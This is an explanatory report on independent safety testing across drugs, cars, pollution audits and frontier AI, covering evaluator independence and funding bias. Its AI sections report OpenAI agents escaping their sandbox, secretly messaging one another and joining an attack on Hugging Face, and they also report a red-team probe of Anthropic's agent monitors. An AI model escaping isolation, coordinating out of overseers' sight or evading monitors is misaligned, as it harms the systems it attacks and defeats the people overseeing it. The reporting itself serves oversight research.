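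Nor do they check whether the study asks the right question. van Zwanenberg, Millstone and Livingston Ortolani (2025), in *Asymmetric evaluations of scientific evidence indicating harm*, give an example from the testing of a maize variety engineered to produce an insecticide. Regulators wanted to know whether the insecticide would harm the green lacewing, an insect that eats crop pests. The usual test fed lacewing larvae on moth eggs coated with the toxin. Even perfect records of that test would not have revealed that the larvae probably swallowed very little of the toxin, because they pierce the eggs and suck out the contents. When ecologists instead fed the larvae caterpillars that had eaten the maize, significantly more larvae died.

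### Do regulators read the evidence evenly?

Van Zwanenberg and colleagues examined whether officials were as sceptical of evidence of safety as of evidence of harm in four assessments of food chemicals and crops. They conclude that officials readily accepted flawed studies that found no harm, but searched for reasons to dismiss studies that found harm.

Their clearest example is a British review of a group of fungicides in the late 1980s. One mouse study tested a substance that forms when these fungicides break down. In one strain, 88% of treated males and all treated females developed liver tumours, compared with 21% of untreated males and no untreated females. The government's advisers thought the substance was unlikely to be responsible because such tumours are common in mice. The same advisers accepted without comment a 1950s study that found no significant effect in groups of only ten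 rats. With so few animals, that study had about a one-in-three chance of missing a rise in the cancer rate from 10% to 60%.

Two of the cases involved enough studies to count:

| Assessment | "No harm" studies that officials discounted | "Possible harm" studies that officials discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Aspartame, EU food regulator (critics' count) | 19 of 81 | 73 of 73 |
| Aspartame, EU food regulator (its own count) | 27 of 78 | 16 of 37 |
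| Glyphosate and genetic damage, German regulator | 3 of 60 | 48 of 49 |

The second row shows the European Food Safety Authority's reply on aspartame, an artificial sweetener. By the authority's count, the difference is 35% against 43%, which could easily be chance. The two sides disagree on how many studies pointed to harm. The critics published a list of the studies and gave a reason for each classification. The regulator's representatives gave only totals and, by 2025, had not answered a request for their list. This makes the critics' count easier to check and, for now, more persuasive.

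The German regulator that assessed the weedkiller glyphosate said it had reproduced company descriptions because there were so many studies, and had added its own comments in italics. But it added no comments on individual studies in the part covering research published after 2000. An analysis for the European Parliament found that this part was copied word for word from the submission by Monsanto, the manufacturer.

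Regulators have a better defence if the academic studies really were worse. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues answer that the German regulator accepted all 16 academic studies that found no genetic damage and none of the 48 that found some. This pattern is suspicious, but the two groups of studies may still have differed in quality. A more convincing test would be to have reviewers grade the methods without seeing the results. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues also chose their four cases partly because they knew them well, and they don't claim that the cases represent all regulation.

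In 2001 the EPA's own scientific advisory panel complained that the agency had judged the lacewing research by standards it did not apply to other studies. Officials were partly at fault in these cases, so having the government run the tests would not necessarily fix the problem. Officials would still have to interpret the results, and they would need enough time and staff to do more than repeat a company's summary.

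### Cars: certify first, check later

American regulation gives carmakers more freedom than it gives drugmakers. NHTSA publishes safety standards and the test procedures it will use to check compliance. The carmaker decides how to satisfy itself that a car complies, attaches a label certifying that it does, and starts selling. It doesn't need government approval first, whereas in Europe a public authority approves each new type of car before sale.

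NHTSA then buys a sample of new vehicles and has contract laboratories test them. If a car fails, the agency can investigate and order a recall, and the maker must fix the fault for free. A maker that discovers a safety defect itself has five working days to tell NHTSA. The system is quick and cheap because the standards are specific enough for another laboratory to repeat the test.

Relying on companies' own tests works badly when the standard doesn't cover the danger and the company keeps quiet. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. Some employees had known about problems with the switch for around a decade. The company's compensation fund eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths. General Motors knew its product best, but that knowledge didn't protect anyone until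 the company shared it. Passing a test also doesn't always mean a product is safe, since a maker can design a car to recognise the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

### What AI developers promise

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks. In these documents, each company sets out which dangers it will test for, what results would call for stronger safeguards, and what it will do if a model produces those results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

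The scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promised. The aviation and nuclear industries have also had decades to develop their methods. But Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the gap was not due to unsolved science. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell when a company has broken a commitment. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaching its own framework.

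Developers also publish safety reports on individual models, often called system cards, which describe their tests and summarise the results. These reports are useful, and some include embarrassing findings. But the developer chooses what goes into them, and readers usually can't see the full record of the tests.

### State laws and the White House accord

American states have begun to turn these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that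 what counts as a violation is unclear. The law may therefore reward a company for promising little. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, signed in March 2026, uses the same size thresholds as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to disclose an incident. Large developers must also send summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally to the state, currently every quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and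 $3 million for later ones, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. A company can still release a dangerous model without incurring these penalties if it describes the model honestly.

Two states have taken further steps towards outside checking. New York has set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' frameworks, and an Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits of compliance from the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California may go further too. In November 2026 the state recommended legislation on safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

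On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check its controls, have an outside auditor assess them, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Three months earlier, an executive order had set up voluntary government review of models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts that review with the accord's reliance on self-policing.

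In early December the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. It is odd that the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls they will audit. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also has no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards the auditors will use (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

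### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Defenders of developer testing can fairly say that the FDA relies on company trials and the public mostly accepts the results. But the FDA has powers over drug companies that no American authority has over AI developers.

| Support | Drugs in the US | Frontier AI in the US, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Companies submit data on individual patients | Companies mostly publish or file summaries |
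| Inspections | FDA staff visit clinics and laboratories | No routine inspections |
| Legal duties | Companies must follow trial rules and report side effects | Some states require frameworks, reports and incident disclosure |
| Power to refuse | Companies need approval before sale | None |

State officials can investigate after something goes wrong. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for information about an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. A subpoena can produce evidence that a voluntary report leaves out, but it comes too late to prevent the incident. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers to demand information and evaluate models, though it does not approve models before release either.

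American AI regulation looks more like car regulation, where companies sell first and answer for problems later. But it is weaker, because NHTSA can buy a car and test it against a published standard. Anyone can buy access to a public AI model, but there is no agreed federal standard to test it against.

Giving AI regulators the FDA's power to refuse approval would have serious drawbacks. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application. AISI found that closed models led freely available ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so freely available models could catch up with a closed model while it waited for approval. Officials would also need to decide what result justified a refusal, which is harder for an AI model than for a drug, whose benefits and side effects they can measure in patients.

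Rules on records would be much easier to copy. Good Laboratory Practice required regulators and companies to agree only on what a laboratory had to write down and keep, not on how much cancer risk was acceptable. An AI equivalent could require developers to keep complete transcripts of their safety tests, identify the exact version of the model they tested, and disclose every run, including the ones that went badly. Inspectors could then repeat a sample of the tests. This would make it much harder to invent or hide results, though it would not show whether a developer had chosen the right tests.

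## The case for independent private evaluators

Private organizations, not only governments, can inspect a developer's tests. Companies already let private accountants check their books and private laboratories test their goods, partly because customers and investors are more likely to believe an outsider. Supporters of private evaluation want a similar arrangement for frontier AI, in which outside specialists would examine a company's confidential records and unreleased models, then publish their conclusions.

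### What private evaluators can offer

Few people know how to test a frontier model well, and AI companies pay them high salaries. Most civil services have fixed pay scales, but a private organisation can set its own salaries. Private evaluators may also be well funded. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, although much of that money would come from a company under evaluation.

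Private evaluators can also start as soon as a company agrees, without waiting for a legislature. METR was testing systems inside Anthropic in March 2026, but the audits that Illinois law requires don't begin until 2027.

Companies may also show a private evaluator things they would hesitate to show officials, because a nonprofit cannot enforce the law against them. OpenAI has reason to be wary of officials, since California sued it in November 2026 over what the state called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, which these competitors would be unlikely to show one another. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges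 independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. But each company had to approve what METR disclosed about it. Companies also trust some governments, since AISI gets to test unreleased models.

A private evaluator can, in principle, use the same methods in any country without a treaty. METR works with the American and British testing centres and gives technical support to the EU's AI Office. There is less evidence that this helps in practice, because all four companies in METR's report are American.

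### A proposal for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed plan for private evaluation. It proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before release and someone can steal its weights even if the model behaves well. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

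Some audits justify more confidence than others, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information. The auditor relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company.
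- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take still less on trust while examining the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- **AAL-4** requires enough access to rule out the possibility that the company has deceived the auditor about anything important.

Depending on the level, auditors might need to see a model's internals, how the company trained it and allocates computing power, and records of management decisions. They would also interview staff. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start with AAL-1 and the leading ones to aim for AAL-2 soon, but they don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. AAL-4 is especially hard because an auditor who sees only what the company provides can't easily know what is missing.

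An AI audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

Their plan still needs the government. They want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs in the industry. These safeguards also matter for the proposal's supporters. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write it, and all three organizations evaluate AI models and could expect more work if companies adopted it. By Henry and Conrad's definition, that is a possible conflict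 of interest, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Moving the evaluators into the building

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API before release. This tells them little about how a company uses its own models, which is increasingly the main source of danger. Developers now have AI agents write code, run experiments and help train new models, often with access to sensitive systems. Whether those agents can do damage depends on their permissions and on who is watching them, and evaluators can't see either through an API.

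*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), published by the research organisation GovAI, argues that evaluators should work inside the company, as inspectors do in banks and nuclear plants. This can be safer for the company's secrets than remote access. A remote evaluator needs login details that a hacker could steal, whereas an evaluator in the office can use the company's own computers and leave sensitive files there. An evaluator in the office can also more easily ask an engineer a follow-up question or notice that a document doesn't match what people do.

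The paper sets out seven choices that a company and its evaluators have to make:

| Choice | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees doing similar work, with reasons given for any refusal |
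| How long to stay | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When to assess | When the company chooses, periodically, after an event, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to set | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
| What to publish | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
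| Where to take serious concerns | A senior employee, the board or a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if others fail to act |

A model is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check for alignment during training as well as afterwards, because a model may show a worrying tendency halfway through training that is no longer visible in the finished version.

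They would let a company remove narrowly defined sensitive information before publication, but not a finding that merely makes it look bad. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions.

Some of the drawbacks are hard to avoid. Evaluators may learn trade secrets and later work for a competitor, although a waiting period before they change jobs would reduce this risk. Confidentiality agreements also can't guarantee that findings stay private. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the company to hand over a report by its security consultant. If assessments are voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

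Charnock and colleagues also mention that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish. Such clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would be a serious weakness, because the public would hear from the evaluators mainly when the company found the results acceptable.

### One person at Anthropic and three at OpenAI

In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, a single METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR reported several previously unknown vulnerabilities and described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that working inside the company helped. But the published account doesn't mention any check of what happened after the monitors raised an alarm, so readers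 can learn little from the exercise about whether staff would have responded properly.

The second assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved.

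METR's researchers initially had two days. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in total, and supplied more complete data after they pointed out gaps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The report would have been much poorer if OpenAI had kept to the original two days. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said the team learned important things about how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

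The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse them. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called this AI analysis "very credulous" because it often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning.

OpenAI also chose the dates the team could investigate, and these excluded a later episode in which agents compromised the company's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought that episode was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a basic account of the scope and terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

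METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its researchers described a subtler pressure in a footnote. METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. An evaluator that admits this is easier to trust, but any evaluator that needs an invitation would face the same pressure.

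### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. The agreements that followed were quite different.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

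Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. An evaluator at the next level up would receive more information and could publish without approval, subject to redactions that it could challenge in public. METR's publishing rights are similar to those at this middle level, but its access is much deeper.

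In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a test of the company's monitoring. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

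| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | A set topic for each assessor; METR chooses its priorities within one training run |
| Limits on information | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
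| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves in advance the staff whom Apollo and Transluce can consult |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can publicly question | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, in Apollo's case |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being legally required to, but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise.

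OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A delay is reasonable when a report would reveal a security flaw the company hasn't fixed. It is harder to justify when the finding is simply embarrassing, so a fixed limit on delays would help.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors'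 teams.

OpenAI and Anthropic can both end these arrangements. Transluce's and Apollo's pilots will end unless OpenAI extends them. Amodei has promised an ongoing arrangement, but no law requires Anthropic to keep METR in particular.

### The company chooses its evaluator

The main objection to voluntary private evaluation is that the company decides which evaluators to admit and can later refuse to have them back, so an evaluator that wants to continue has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that American bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away because it dislikes their report.

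Supporters can point out that METR has published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic. In November 2026, shortly before the company's planned stock market listing, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. After analysing internal data for about 11 weeks, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, arguing in part that the details could help others speed up.

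This is evidence that an evaluator can contradict the company that invited it. But it is only one case, and the company had publicly committed to outside scrutiny. Nobody can know what an evaluator would have found at a company that never let it in.

Another reply is that publishing the terms discourages interference. If OpenAI withheld an important document and Apollo reported this, readers could discount the company's assurances. This works best when the evaluator knows the document exists. It also requires the public to notice a sentence about access in a long technical report and care about it.

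Brundage and colleagues would go further and standardise the terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Assigning auditors independently might also help. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, environmental auditors reported pollution more accurately when factories no longer chose and paid them.

Even a fully independent evaluator needs AI company employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

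The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can legitimately punish someone for leaking secrets, including to an evaluator. But other employees can't see the evidence either, and some may decide it is safer to say nothing to outsiders. An evaluator's contract with the company can't fully solve this problem unless it states clearly what staff may share and protects those who share it.

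### When the law requires an outside evaluator

A legal requirement would stop a company from avoiding scrutiny altogether. It would also reduce the disadvantage a company accepts when it invites evaluators in and its competitors don't.

Illinois has taken this step with SB 315, though its audit requirement was not yet in force in early December 2026. Large frontier developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year, but they can choose the auditor and replace it the following year. The auditor will check compliance with the law, so a clean audit would not necessarily mean that the developer's models are safe. Developers must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

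The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice focuses more on the models themselves. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter must have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, as well as testing them internally. The code makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations can do embedded assessments. If other kinds of evaluator are equally scarce, developers may be able to use the second exception quite often.

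## Whether the result depends on who pays for the test

It is hard to tell whether evaluators are lenient towards the companies that choose and pay them, because usually nobody knows what an impartial evaluator would have reported. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat that tested this. The researchers changed how a random half of a group of factories got their pollution auditors, then had other people measure the same pollution again.

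### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, each plant hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons. They measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke and reported to the state regulator.

The formal safeguards were strict. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some measurements.

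The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the usual system.

| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | A second team, which remeasured 20% of readings |
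| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors, from the second year |

The second team came from engineering colleges that never audited plants of this kind. It arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Near the end of the experiment, it also visited a sample of plants audited under the usual system, where the auditors didn't know anyone might check their work.

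Those visits showed how unreliable audits were under the usual system. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, and put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The second team found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

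The changed system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% of the second team's readings.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report that a plant complied when the plant had not chosen the firm. This is evidence against the explanation that the new system attracted more honest firms. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it more accurately when they had less to lose by doing so.

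Plants responded by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the usual system also influenced the average, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the effect. The evidence on false reports is therefore stronger than the estimate of how much pollution fell.

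### Whether the money made the difference

Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work in isolation. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, whoever paid them. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

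Auditors in the changed system began to earn bonuses for accuracy only in the second year, and the pollution they reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonuses started. This suggests that rewarding accuracy helped, on top of the other changes. But every auditor in the changed system became eligible at the same time, so something else that happened then could have caused the jump.

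Gujarat adopted a version of the new system in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and academic auditors recheck their work, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research. According to J-PAL, the plants still pay, but the cost is fixed. Because the assignment is random, they can't switch to a friendlier auditor. The experiment didn't test this version, so it is unclear how much accuracy the state gave up by having the plants pay.

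Paying AI evaluators from a common fund would not be enough to make them independent if companies could still choose who gets access to their models. Even an evaluator like METR, which took no payment from OpenAI, depends on the company for future access.

### Drug trials

Researchers can rarely assign funders at random the way Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors, so they usually compare the results of finished studies by who paid for them. The largest body of evidence is in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, combined 75 papers that each compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

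Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies would find that the product worked, and 67 would reach a favourable conclusion. Only four papers had looked at whether funding affected findings about side effects, and their results varied widely, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether it did, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in harm claims.

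Company-funded trials did no worse on the usual quality checks, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives the real drug. Applying those checks would therefore not have removed the difference. However, the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their own results less often, and a careful reader can spot that mismatch without knowing anything about the laboratory.

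Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, listed several ways a sponsor can influence a study, from the research question to the "spin" in the conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). One is the choice of comparison, because a new drug is more likely to look good against a placebo than against the best existing treatment. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug.

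A trial like that can be honest, and regulators often want placebo comparisons. Companies also have good reason to spend large sums only on drugs that did well in earlier tests, which would produce more favourable results even if nobody was biased. Bero called the evidence of bias "definitive", but the review itself rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Company-funded trials are more favourable, but it is less clear how much of the difference is bias.

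The pattern has persisted in recent research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials that combined industry money with other funding. The most-cited trials aren't typical, since a drug that works attracts more citations than one that fails, but this applies to both groups, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference.

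### Mobile phones

A smaller review, *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006), covered mobile phones, a technology that many people feared. It included 59 laboratory studies in which researchers exposed volunteers to the kind of radio waves that phones emit and measured outcomes such as brain activity, memory, hormone levels and symptoms. Huss and colleagues recorded whether each study reported at least one statistically significant effect.

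| Who funded the study | Studies | Reported an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications industry only | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Public agencies or charities | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Industry and others together | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Not reported | 22 | 17 (77%) |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of reporting an effect were 4 to 8 for industry-funded studies and 9 to 2 for publicly funded ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.11, meaning the odds were about one-ninth as high for industry-funded studies. With so few studies, the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.02, which would be an enormous difference, and 0.78, which would be a modest one.

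The two groups of studies also differed in what they tested and how. None of the industry-funded studies tested memory or other mental abilities, whereas three of the 11 publicly funded ones did. The publicly funded studies usually placed the antenna next to the ear, as in a phone call, but only a third of the industry-funded ones clearly did. Huss and colleagues still found a large gap after adjusting for factors like these, but they had to adjust for one factor at a time because 59 studies were too few to adjust for several at once.

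The standard for an "effect" here is also low. If phones did nothing, a study that made ten unrelated measurements would still have a 40% chance of at least one significant result by luck. The typical publicly funded study made ten measurements, and the typical industry-funded study made 17 or 18. The extra measurements should have produced more false alarms, yet the industry-funded studies reported fewer effects. The industry may have left some results out. Some academics may also have measured many things and written up whatever turned out to be significant.

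Huss and colleagues said it was unclear which kind of funding gave the most accurate answer, since public agencies and charities might favour researchers who already believed that phones were harmful. Studies with mixed funding scored best on quality, and most of them reported effects. Nobody knew whether any of these effects, such as a small change in brain waves, would make a person ill.

### Bisphenol A: none of 11 against 94 of 104

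Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. Small amounts get into food, and BPA can act like the hormone oestrogen in the body. Scientists have argued for decades about whether very low doses do harm.

vom Saal (2005), in *Low-dose BPA*, counted the animal studies published by the end of 2004. None of the 11 industry-funded studies had reported effects at low doses, but 94 of the 104 government-funded studies had, or 90%. "Low" meant less than 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, which was then the lowest dose that American regulators considered harmful. In 31 publications, researchers reported effects below the official safe dose for people, which was a thousand times lower.

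Chance can't explain a gap that large, but factors other than industry bias could. Frederick vom Saal, a biologist at the University of Missouri, had done some of the research that found effects, and he was writing to rebut a plastics trade association. His count weighted small and large experiments equally. University researchers may also be less likely to publish experiments that found no effect.

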